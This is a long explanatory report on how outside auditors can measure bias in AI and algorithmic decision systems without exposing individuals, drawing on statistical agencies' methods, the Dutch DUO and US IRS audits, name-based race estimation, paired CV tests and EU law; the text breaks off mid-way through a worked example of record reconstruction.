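# How outside auditors can test AI systems for bias without exposing individuals: what statistical agencies have learned

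## What a bias audit needs and whom it can expose

An algorithmic bias audit tests whether an automated system treats groups of people differently. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, courts to estimate who will reoffend, and welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate. To test one, an auditor has to know who belongs to which group. This requires data on sensitive attributes, which are personal characteristics such as race, origin, religion or disability. People suffer unequal treatment because of these attributes and can be harmed by their disclosure. The data that would show discrimination against a group can therefore also expose its members.

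National statistical agencies, the public bodies that run censuses and official surveys, have faced a similar conflict for decades: they must publish accurate figures about groups while keeping each respondent's answers secret. They have added noise to their figures, published less detail, released artificial records in place of real ones, and let approved researchers work with the real records under supervision. A company could give an auditor access to its data in any of these ways, and the agencies' experience gives some idea of the drawbacks of each.

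### Who audits, and why the audit needs sensitive attributes

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a target against stated expectations, meant to provide accountability. A team inside the company can meet that definition if it is separate enough from the people who built the system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) includes audit firms, standards bodies, researchers, civil society groups and government organisations among outside auditors.

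Writers disagree about what to call outside auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for auditors hired by the organisation they audit and "third-party" for those who are not. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses "external" only for those with no employment or contractual ties to the organisation they audit, which excludes paid consultants. In this report, the auditor is the outside party that tests a system, and the auditee is the organisation whose system is tested. Whether the auditee hired the auditor still affects access. A hired auditor has a contract that sets the scope of the work, while a journalist often has to find the data without the auditee's help.

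A model that never receives an applicant's race can still discriminate by race, as *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) explains. Leaving the attribute out prevents disparate treatment, which is treating two otherwise identical people differently because of it. But a model can often infer the attribute from other facts. Car insurers, for instance, collect detailed records of how people drive, and these may stand in for characteristics the insurer never asked about. The result can be disparate impact, where decisions disadvantage one group more than others without good justification. To detect this, an auditor has to match each decision to the group of the person it concerns, so someone still has to record that group.

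### Measuring a disparity

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's members who get the favourable decision. A parity metric compares such a measure between groups, as a difference or a ratio.

Other parity metrics compare error rates, which also require knowing what the right decision would have been for each person. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative true outcome whom the system marks as positive. For a tool that predicts reoffending, it is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had flagged. In hiring, the rate is much harder to measure because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done the job. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system built with staff of the job platform InfoJobs, and reports that it was unfeasible to label by hand who was qualified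 for each of many job offers. A matching algorithm can supply the labels, but it may build bias into the definition of "qualified".

Restrictions on data can also force an auditor's choice of metric. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports once settled for a difference in selection rates because the data holder refused, on privacy grounds, to release the true outcomes.

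Selection rates are enough for an invented example. A company's hiring model screens 10,000 applicants from three groups, with these results:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Difference from A | Ratio to A | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 2,700 | 30% | – | 1.00 | 0.5 points |
| B | 950 | 228 | 24% | −6 points | 0.80 | 1.4 points |
| C | 50 | 9 | 18% | −12 points | 0.60 | 5.4 points |

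American regulators have long used a four-fifths rule to judge this ratio. Under the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's ratio is exactly 0.8, and one fewer selection, 227 instead of 228, would lower it to 0.796, below the threshold. Group C's ratio is far below the threshold, but the guidelines make an exception for differences that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant, and they allow an employer's results over a longer period to be considered instead.

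The rule may soon cease to be federal guidance. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review points out that Title VII, the statute behind the guidelines, remains in force with its disparate-impact framework, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it.

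### The smallest group

The standard error of a rate *p* in a group of *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For group B this gives √(0.24 × 0.76 / 950), or 1.4 percentage points. For group C it gives √(0.18 × 0.82 / 50), or 5.4 points. The company has counted every applicant, so the 18% is exact for these 50 people. The standard error measures how far the rate might move with another 50 applicants of the same kind, and an auditor has to allow for that before blaming the model for a result that may be due to chance.

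Group C's margin of error is large enough to leave the finding in doubt. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from 7.4% to 28.6% and just excludes group A's 30%. He and colleagues mention the Wilson interval as an alternative that may behave better in small samples. That interval runs from 9.8% to 30.8%, which includes 30%. Whether the widest gap in the table counts as established therefore depends on which textbook formula the auditor picks. Three more selections in group C would have raised its ratio to 0.80, the same as group B's.

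Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object to fixed thresholds because they treat a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. They propose a significance test that adapts to the size of the group. If there are at least 30 people in each of four cells (selected and rejected, inside the group and outside it), they use a standard large-sample test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian one. Group C, with nine selections, gets the Bayesian test, and with a flat prior the interval for its gap still includes zero. Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system rejects 90% of everybody, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before the test can detect a disadvantage.

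The auditor would need about 770 applicants from group C, roughly fifteen times as many as applied, to estimate that group's rate as precisely as group B's.

In practice, audits tend to leave out small groups or give them little weight. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits can be reproduced, computes selection rates only for groups with at least 100 records, so group C would not appear in its results. A measure by Kearns and colleagues, which Ferrara and colleagues discuss, includes such groups but multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. C's gap is about twice B's but counts for about a tenth as much on this measure. Both choices are statistically defensible, but they mean that a company could treat group C very badly for years without an audit detecting it.

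Group C's small size makes its selection rate hard to measure and also makes its members easy to expose. One person's result moves C's selection rate by two percentage points, B's by a tenth of a point and A's by about a hundredth. An auditor might reasonably ask for the rates in each of the company's ten job families, because a disparity may come from one kind of job. Each family would have about 900 applicants from group A but only about five from group C. Only nine group C applicants were selected, so three or four families probably have none. Anyone who knows a group C applicant in one of those families would learn from the table that the company turned that person down. Individual records are riskier still, because an age and a postcode may be enough to identify one member of a group of 50.

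Finer detail on group C would help the auditor locate the problem but would expose more people. Adding noise protects them but adds error to a rate that is already uncertain by more than five points. Zaccour and colleagues see the same difficulty with groups defined by several attributes, such as older women of one ethnic origin. These groups often contain the most vulnerable people, who may need the most privacy, yet an auditor needs at least several hundred records on each group even when the data are otherwise good.

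### Four parties and their secrets

The auditee holds the model, the applications and the decisions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists three things that owners of AI systems fear outside access could compromise: their users' data, the security of their systems and the value of their intellectual property. The paper treats these fears as legitimate. An employer may also have a less legitimate fear, that an audit could find a disparity and lead to a lawsuit.

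The auditor also has reason to keep its test questions secret. Beers and Toner note that a company that sees the questions in advance can train its system to pass them. A commercial auditor may also regard the questions as its own property. In a hiring audit, the questions would be made-up CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent origin, and these are of little use once the company can recognise them.

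Sometimes the auditee itself holds the sensitive attributes, but many organisations have never collected them or have collected them incompletely. In the public employment agency's data that *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines, 24.0% of records lack gender and 14.5% lack country of origin. A government body may hold the missing data, or a research centre or charity may collect it for the audit. An outside holder wants to keep each person's answers from both the auditee and the auditor, because people will stop answering if the promise of secrecy is broken.

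In the scheme of Kilbertus and colleagues, the people in the data want the model to be fair, but they also want to keep their sensitive attributes from everyone else, including the regulator. Job applicants have particular reason to be wary of the company deciding whether to hire them. A scheme by He and colleagues even hides from the employer whether a candidate answered the questions, so that the employer cannot hold a refusal against anyone.

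In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Consent is a weak exception in hiring because applicants may not feel free to refuse. An amendment to the EU's AI Act has since added another route. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Under the new Article 4a, as summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the provider of a high-risk system may exceptionally process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, so whether the provider may use the sensitive data depends partly on how well those substitutes work in an audit.

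### Three levels of access

What an auditor can learn and whom the audit can expose depend first on what the auditee hands over. Zaccour and colleagues distinguish three levels.

At the most restricted level, the auditor gets only group tables, such as confusion matrices, which count the correct and incorrect decisions of each kind for every group. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such tables in 2021 when it investigated the tax administration's algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud, but its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. In the hiring example, the tables would give the number of people who applied and the number selected in each of the three groups.

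At the next level, the auditor gets individual records and the model's outputs for them, or can run the records through the model to get those outputs. The news organisation ProPublica worked this way in 2016, when it used a public records request to obtain data on people whom the COMPAS tool had scored for their risk of reoffending. The hiring auditor would receive 10,000 rows, each with a group, a decision and whatever else the company included, and could look for the job or the question on the form that produces B's lower rate. Statistical agencies call such a file microdata, and its 50 rows on group C are the most sensitive part.

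The remaining level consists of individual records without the model's outputs. The auditor knows what type of model the auditee uses, trains a copy on part of the data and tests the copy on the rest. The closest real case that Zaccour and colleagues offer is a 2023 audit of the French family allowance fund's fraud detection algorithm. The non-profit La Quadrature du Net rebuilt the model without any labelled data and tested it on simulated profiles of typical claimants. This level can serve the people in the data poorly, because the holder still shares their records while the auditor tests only a copy that may differ from the real system.

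Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits at all three levels, and their results favour noisy group tables for a first diagnosis but not as a substitute for individual records. But auditors seldom get to choose their level of access. In a plain-language summary, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), the same researchers observe that financial auditors have mandated access to information, while the AI sector has no bodies with equivalent powers.

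### How far the comparison with statistical agencies goes

A statistical agency collects sensitive facts about people under a legal promise of confidentiality, but it also has a duty to publish, so it cannot withhold everything. An auditor with public purposes is in much the same position, and group C would pose the same problem for a census office as for the auditor. The agencies also have the advantage of a long public debate, which company auditing lacks. For decades, demographers, computer scientists, local governments and courts have argued over how much accuracy a given protection destroys and whether the danger it guards against is real.

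Statistical agencies have a harder task in one respect, because they publish to everyone and cannot know what other data a reader has. Their tables have to be safe whoever reads them. An auditor can sign a contract, work under supervision and face penalties for misuse, so an audit can sometimes rely on rules about how the auditor uses the data.

The other, more serious difference is motive. A statistical agency's staff may choose a bad method for blurring figures, but they do not stand to gain if one town's poverty rate comes out too low. An auditee may well gain if a disparity disappears, and protecting privacy gives it a respectable way to make that happen. A statistical agency might, in good faith, withhold results for any group with fewer than 100 people. If the hiring company applied the same rule to its applicants, it would remove the 0.60 from the audit and leave group B, at exactly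 four-fifths, as the worst result in the table.

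## Where the sensitive attribute comes from

Filling in the hiring table requires knowing which group each of the 10,000 applicants belongs to, and often nobody at the company knows. The auditor can ask the applicants, have a statistical agency match them to its own records, or estimate each person's group from facts such as surname and address. The auditor can also test the model on invented profiles instead of real people. These methods differ in whom they expose and how they distort the result.

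### Asking people

Researchers usually check every other method against people's own answers. But collecting those answers creates a new file of sensitive facts about named people, and many of those asked will decline to answer.

Refusals to answer matter most in small groups. Suppose 30 of the 50 applicants in group C answer. If they are typical of the group, the standard error of C's selection rate rises from 5.4 to 7.0 points. But they may not be typical, especially if the company asks after announcing its decisions, because rejected applicants have less reason to help. If all nine successful applicants answer but only 21 of the 41 rejected ones do, group C's measured rate is 30%, the same as group A's, and the audit misses the disparity. Asking before the decision avoids this error, but applicants are then warier of answering.

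Apple asked users for demographic data without building a central file of their answers. When it let iPhone users in some US states add official IDs to its Wallet app, it wanted to know whether the process failed more often for some groups. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* describes how Apple analysed the data on users' own phones, added statistical noise, and limited retention to 90 days. Users had to opt in, which respects their choice, but those who opted in may differ from those who didn't.

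### Linking to an agency's records: the DUO audit

A statistical agency may already hold the sensitive attribute. The auditee can send its records to the agency, which can match them to its own and return only totals for each group. A 2024 Dutch audit worked this way.

The student finance agency DUO pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and some students claimed it without living at the address they gave. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO used a risk profile to help decide whom to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the profile scored recipients from 0 to 180 on three criteria: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and students living near their parents got higher scores. Staff then went down the list and manually selected whom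 to investigate. The profile was a fixed set of rules, and a minister wrote in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it neither learned from data nor used AI. The profile did not use a student's origin.

Journalists reported in 2023 that students with a migration background were heavily over-represented among those who contested DUO's findings. The consultancy PwC then studied migration statistics by postcode, but nobody had reliable figures on the students themselves. Investigators had relied on surnames and assessments until the linkage, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*.

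DUO sent its student records to Statistics Netherlands, which linked them to its own data on where students and their parents were born. On 6 May 2024, Statistics Netherlands returned group-level figures on more than 300,000 students to DUO and its outside auditor, the NGO Algorithm Audit. Algorithm Audit had requested the origins of 1,401 groups of students over five years, defined by the profile's criteria, the risk category and the outcome of each step (*Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen*, 2024). Statistics Netherlands rounded the counts to tens and gave figures only for groups of more than ten people.

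The results for 2014, the last year in which students at every level of education could get the grant, were as follows:

| Step | Students | Share with a non-European migration background | Likelihood relative to students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | – |
| Rated high risk by the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Selected by staff for a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
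| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 times |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% | not reported |

Algorithm Audit traced the disparity in the risk profile to two of its criteria, type of education and distance from parents. At the lowest vocational level, 63.3% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at universities. The share was 42.1% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents but not at the same postcode, and 11.1% among those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. The age criterion worked in the opposite direction, because older students were more likely to have a non-European background, but it did not cancel out the other two. The government later told the Tweede Kamer (2024) that type of education had not been relevant enough to justify its use.

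Manual selection made the disparity much larger. Among students whom the profile rated high risk, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Among students rated low risk, the ratio was 1.8. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced and suggested that work instructions, such as a rule exempting student houses from visits, might be responsible. An audit of the algorithm alone would have found the factor of 2.0 but not the factor of 6.2.

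DUO could find misuse only among the students it checked, and it checked students with a non-European background far more often. The last row of the table therefore does not show that these students broke the rules more often. Checks on a random sample could have shown whether they did, but the existing sample was too small.

The 2019 figures are less clear-cut. Students with a non-European background were then slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating, at 0.9 times the rate. Many were in an "unknown" category because DUO had no address for their parents. Staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

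The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, had already apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, based on PwC's study. In the letter that sent the linked figures to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), he wrote that the distortion seemed even stronger than PwC had suggested and promised a different system of checks. The state has since accepted liability. A later letter from the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap (2026) offers €500 to about 12,000 people who had a home visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to about 10,000 whom DUO had fined or ordered to repay. The ministry expects to spend €80 million, about half of it on administration.

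This design kept every student's origin from both DUO and the auditor. But it gave Statistics Netherlands a list of the students whom DUO had suspected and penalised, so the public had to trust the agency with that list too. The auditor could analyse only the groups it had requested in advance, and it had to accept the agency's categories, which count the grandchildren of migrants as Dutch. In the hiring example, a rule against figures for groups of ten or fewer would hide group C's nine selections. The design also depends on an agency that holds the attribute for nearly everyone and on a legal way for a company to send it records.

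### Could the audit have managed without data on origin?

Algorithm Audit also tried Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering, a method that needs no sensitive attribute. It starts with everyone in a single cluster and uses a chosen measure, here whether the profile rated a person high risk. At each step it takes the cluster whose members differ most on that measure and splits it in two according to their other characteristics. An analyst then looks at who is in the clusters with the worst results.

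Holstege and colleagues later ran the analysis again with stricter statistical tests, reserving a fifth of the data to check that the differences were not due to chance. They found three clusters among the 214,599 students with a known risk category in 2014:

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: university students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
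| 2: mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3: mostly vocational students, often near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The ranking matches the linked audit, but this was an easy test. The researchers gave the method the same three characteristics that the risk profile used, so it was likely to find the groups that the profile scored highly. They needed the figures from Statistics Netherlands to learn that the third cluster contained many students with a non-European background. Without those figures, an auditor would have known only that vocational students living near their parents got high scores, which was already clear from the rules.

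The method also works poorly for small groups. The lowest minimum cluster size Holstege and colleagues considered was 5,000 students, a hundred times the size of group C. They present the tool as a starting point for human experts, which seems right. It can help them decide where to look when no demographic data exist, but it cannot measure a disparity between demographic groups without data on who belongs to them.

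### Estimating from names and addresses

The United States has no population register from which an auditor could look up everyone's race. Auditors there often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which produces a proxy estimate: a probability that a person belongs to each group. It combines two kinds of census table. One gives the racial make-up of the people who share a surname, and the other shows where the members of each group live. For each group the auditor calculates

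P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

and then scales the results so that they add up to one.

In an invented example, 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A, 38% to group B and 2% to group C. Her neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 of all A members in the country, four in 10,000 of all B members and one in 10,000 of all C members. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood share, and leaving out the common factor of 1/10,000, gives 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 for A, 0.38 × 4 = 1.52 for B and 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 for C, which add up to 2.14. The probability that she belongs to group B is therefore 1.52 / 2.14, or 71%, although group A was the most likely based on her surname alone.

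The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where a person lives. It also assumes that the applicants resemble the general population and that the census tables are accurate and detailed enough, though the disputes over census protection have cast doubt on the tables. Applicants don't have to do anything, but the method assigns each of them a guessed race without their knowledge. LinkedIn has used encryption to keep such guesses hidden while computing totals from them.

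Even a fairly accurate proxy can distort a parity metric. Leaving group C aside, the auditor might place each applicant in the more likely group and mislabel 190 of the 950 B applicants as A and 180 of the 9,000 A applicants as B. If the model selects the mislabelled people at the same rate as the rest of their true group, the measured rates are 25.1% for B and 29.9% for A. The ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.84, and the company passes the four-fifths test comfortably.

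The same number of mistakes can also exaggerate the gap. Suppose the model marks down applicants from neighbourhoods where many members of group B live. The A applicants whom BISG mislabels tend to live there, and the model selects only 15% of them. The mislabelled B applicants live in mostly A neighbourhoods, and the model selects 30% of them. The measured ratio then falls to 0.70, although the true ratio is still 0.80. The auditor cannot tell from the proxy data alone which case applies.

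Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, analysed this problem mathematically and tested it on mortgage applications. Placing each person in one group generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the probability the analyst required for placement. They also examined a weighted method, which would count the applicant above as 71% of a B applicant and 28% of an A applicant. This tended to understate the disparity, because people with the same surname and neighbourhood get the same probabilities, so any difference in how a model treats the A and B members among them disappears from the estimate.

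*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, by Kallus, Mao and Zhou, shows that more data of the same kind will not generally solve this. One dataset connects names and addresses to decisions, and another connects them to race, but neither connects race to decisions, so many disparities can fit both datasets equally well. An auditor can therefore usually justify only a range, and needs further assumptions to narrow it to a single figure.

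Studies of real lending data have also found errors in both directions. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reviews two mortgage studies in which BISG led researchers to overestimate disparities, and a study of loan approvals in which proxies made disparities look smaller. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) tries to correct the error by assuming that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, place and other recorded characteristics. It applies this approach to claims for the US mortgage interest tax deduction. The assumption is plausible for a tax deduction, but less so for a hiring model that reads applicants' names.

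### Race and US tax audits

The best-known use of such estimates is a study of audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not ask taxpayers their race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined whether the IRS still audited Black taxpayers more often. Through a partnership with the Treasury, they had access to 148 million tax returns and about 780,000 audits, mainly from 2014, according to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*. They estimated race with a version of BISG that also uses first names.

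Researchers studying IRS audits could only estimate each taxpayer's race, so they calculated the racial disparity in two ways whose errors should run in opposite directions. The first method weights taxpayers by their estimated probability of being Black. It gives too low a figure if, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits those who are Black more often. The second method fits a straight line relating audit rates to that probability. It gives too high a figure if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS more often audits those whose names and addresses suggest that they are Black. If both conditions hold, the true disparity lies between the two estimates.

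To check the conditions, Elzayn and colleagues matched tax records to voter registrations in North Carolina, where voters report their own race. Both conditions held there. The check covers only registered voters in one state, so applying it to the whole country means assuming that the conditions also hold for everyone else, but it is far better than assuming that the errors cancel out.

Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* reports that the gap was between 0.81 and 1.24 percentage points. Because audits are rare, this means the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Even the lowest estimate is a large disparity, so the range is narrow enough to support the conclusion. A range this wide would not be precise enough for group B in the hiring audit, where the legal question depends on whether the ratio is slightly above or below 0.80.

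Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Black taxpayers file 21% of these claims but face 43% of the resulting audits, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*. Elzayn and colleagues attribute the disparity among claimants largely to a policy of looking for overclaimed credits rather than other kinds of underpayment. If the IRS audited the same number of claimants but selected them by total underreported tax, it would audit fewer Black taxpayers and detect more noncompliance, though each audit would cost more.

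### Testing with invented profiles

An auditor can also test a system without collecting anyone's attributes. In a paired test, the auditor writes a CV, makes a copy that differs only in a name or another sign of the sensitive attribute, and submits both to the system. Since everything else is identical, a consistent difference in the results must come from that change. Economists used invented CVs to test human employers long before they used them on software. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with White-sounding names got about 50% more replies than those with Black-sounding names.

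With software, the tests are cheap enough to run on a much larger scale. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. If a fixed score were the cut-off for hiring, these differences would change a candidate's chances by about one to three percentage points.

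Results can depend on how realistic the test is. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details such as a company's name, its description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Anti-discrimination instructions that had worked in simpler tests then failed. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, and the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The two studies disagree about the treatment of Black men, so an auditor should test the system with the prompts and settings the company uses.

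Auditors can test general chatbots in the same way. Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked language models for advice about named people, such as how much to offer for a used bicycle or car. The advice was least favourable for names common among Black women. Putting a relevant number in the question, for example a typical price, largely removed the difference.

Paired tests are attractive for group C because only 50 real people applied, and the auditor can quickly invent thousands more applicants without putting any real person's data at risk. However, the invented applicants in each pair differ only in the sensitive attribute, while real groups differ in other ways too. A paired test of DUO's risk profile that changed only the student's name would have found no disparity, because the profile considered only education, age and distance. Paired tests detect a direct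 response to the attribute but can miss indirect discrimination, the kind for which the Dutch government apologised. They also can't measure how many real applicants lost out.

Names are also imperfect signals. A name may suggest social class or age as well as race. Some attributes, such as many disabilities, can't be signalled by a name, so the auditor has to mention them in the CV, perhaps through membership of an association. This may change how the system judges the applicant's experience.

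### What EU law allows

Invented profiles largely avoid data protection law, but the other methods do not. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception to the general ban on processing sensitive data, but only for providers of high-risk systems, roughly the companies that develop them. An employer that bought a hiring tool could not rely on the exception.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which has been in force since July. The exception now also covers deployers (the organisations that use a system) and AI systems and models that are not high-risk. The legislators explain that bias can arise from how an organisation uses a system, and give tools that score applications for public permits as an example outside the high-risk category.

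The conditions remain strict. The organisation must show that other data would not suffice, secure and pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict and document access, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The law states explicitly that the newly covered organisations have no duty to look for bias.

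One condition of Article 4a is that other parties may not receive or otherwise access the sensitive data. Read literally, this would stop the hiring company from using Article 4a to give an auditor the 10,000 records with each applicant's origin. The text is unclear on whether a hired auditor working inside the company's own systems counts as another party. An independent auditor probably does, and would need a different legal basis or a design in which only totals leave the company. A separate reform of EU data law, including the GDPR, is still under negotiation. On 21 October 2026, national governments agreed on their position, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site Netzpolitik.

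### Objections to collecting the data

Some people object to collecting sensitive attributes even for a good purpose and with strong security. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies, has studied the harms. An organisation may put people in a category they do not recognise as their own, or use their data for something they never expected. The risks are greatest for groups that already face discrimination, including people of colour, women and LGBTQIA+ people. Partnership on AI asked experts to consider the kind of technique Apple had used, and they concluded that protecting privacy was not enough to deal with the harms of collection, let alone algorithmic bias.

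Data can also later be used in ways that the people who collected them did not intend. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands used population registers that recorded religion to find Jews. Consent and the original holder's promises do not protect people when somebody else takes control of the records. This is a strong argument for keeping the data only briefly, and for not collecting an attribute at all where another method will do.

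Refusing to collect the sensitive attribute has drawbacks too. DUO held no data on its students' origin, but this did not protect them. Holstege and colleagues note that the unequal treatment went unnoticed for more than ten years. Refusal also does not prevent miscategorisation, since an auditor without real data may turn to BISG, which assigns people to groups without asking them. Linkage avoids new collection, but only because the state has already gathered the attribute. The Dutch registers show how useful and how dangerous such stored data can be.

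The experts whom Partnership on AI consulted considered demographic data important for finding harm to groups and did not recommend giving up on it. They favoured active consent, a clear explanation of what people would be sharing, short retention periods and oversight of the queries that analysts may run. They also wanted organisations to agree on a definition of fairness and to commit staff, time and money to the work. Otherwise, people risk having their data disclosed for an audit that may change nothing.

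## How published totals can reveal individuals

An audit report will normally contain only totals, such as the 9 applicants selected out of 50 in group C, regardless of how the auditor obtains the sensitive attribute. Statistical agencies long treated totals as safer than individual records and protected them less. The US Census Bureau abandoned that view after its own researchers reconstructed millions of individual census records from published tables. Their experiment started a dispute about what counts as a disclosure, which an auditor also needs to decide before publishing anything.

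### Kinds of disclosure

Identity disclosure occurs when someone works out which record belongs to a named person. Attribute disclosure occurs when someone learns a sensitive fact about a named person, with or without finding the record. For instance, if a published table shows that the model rejected every group C applicant in a job family, anyone who knows that an acquaintance was one of those applicants learns that he was rejected, without knowing which record is his.

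Membership disclosure reveals that a person is in the data, which can be sensitive in itself. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* describes how Homer and colleagues compared one person's genome with a study's published averages and with those of the general population, and could tell whether that person had taken part. If everyone in such a study has a disease, knowing that someone took part reveals their diagnosis. In a hiring audit, an employer could learn from membership that one of its staff has been applying elsewhere.

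The purpose of an audit is to learn general facts about a group, which is different from disclosing an individual's data. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents identified as White alone in 2020. Anyone who guesses that a particular resident is White will probably be right. But the guess would be just as good if that resident had never answered the census, so the census has not disclosed her answer. The paper tests for disclosure by comparing what an attacker can infer about a person from the published figures with what the attacker could infer if the agency had left out that person's record.

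The test also works for the hiring audit. A reader who guesses that a particular group C applicant was rejected has an 82% chance of being right. If one rejected applicant's record were left out, the figures would be 40 rejections out of 49, and the chance would still be 81.6%. But if she were the only group C applicant in a table for one job family, the entry would reveal her result, and leaving her out would remove the entry. A company therefore can't refuse to publish group C's 18% success rate merely because it reflects badly on the group or the company, but it has a better case for withholding the table by job family.

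### Differencing

Two reports that are harmless separately can reveal information about an individual when compared. For example, an auditor reports that the model selected 9 of 50 applicants in group C. One applicant then withdraws and has her data deleted, and the auditor repeats the audit with the remaining 9,999 people. The new report gives 9 of 49 for group C and unchanged figures for groups A and B. Anyone who knows who withdrew can conclude that she belonged to group C and that the model had rejected her.

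This is called differencing, because it reveals information about one person by subtracting one published result from another. Percentages can be enough, because removing one unsuccessful applicant changes the success rate from 18.0% (9 of 50) to 18.4% (9 of 49). Rounding to whole percentages would hide this change, but it would not protect everyone equally. If the applicant had been one of the nine successful ones, the rounded rate would still have visibly fallen, from 18% to 16%.

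Differencing, or comparing overlapping totals, can reveal a person's result even if nobody withdraws from the data. If one table shows that 9 of 50 applicants in group C were successful, and another shows 9 of 49 for those under 60, then the group's only applicant aged 60 or over was unsuccessful. *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2019) illustrates the smallest case, in which a published figure covers two people. Each can subtract their own contribution and infer the other's age.

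Geneticists have the same problem when they publish several studies of overlapping groups. *Reconstructing Genotypes in Private Genomic Databases from Genetic Risk Scores* recommends using the same participants in every analysis and excluding anyone with missing data from all of them. An auditor could likewise fix the list of applicants before the first analysis. But if an applicant later withdraws, the auditor must either keep her data against her wishes or remove it and create a difference between the results that exposes her. Waiting to remove anyone until several people have withdrawn would make it harder to attribute a change to any one of them.

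### Reconstruction

Reconstruction means using many published tables to work out the individual records they were compiled from. Each published figure gives an equation that the records must satisfy, and enough equations may leave only one possible set of records.

A hypothetical block has four residents. A table of sex by age shows one woman and one man under 40, and one woman and one man over 40. A table of sex by group shows that both women belong to group A, while one man belongs to A and the other to B. A table of age by group shows that both younger residents belong to A, while one older resident belongs to A and the other to B. No table combines sex, age and group.

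Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ stand for the younger and older woman, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the younger and older man. Each equals 1 if that person belongs to group B and 0 otherwise. The tables then give four equations:

- *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 0, because no woman belongs to B
- *m*₁ + *m*₂ = 1, because one man does
- *w*₁ + *m*₁ = 0, because nobody under 40 does
- *w*₂ + *m*₂ = 1, because one person over 40 does

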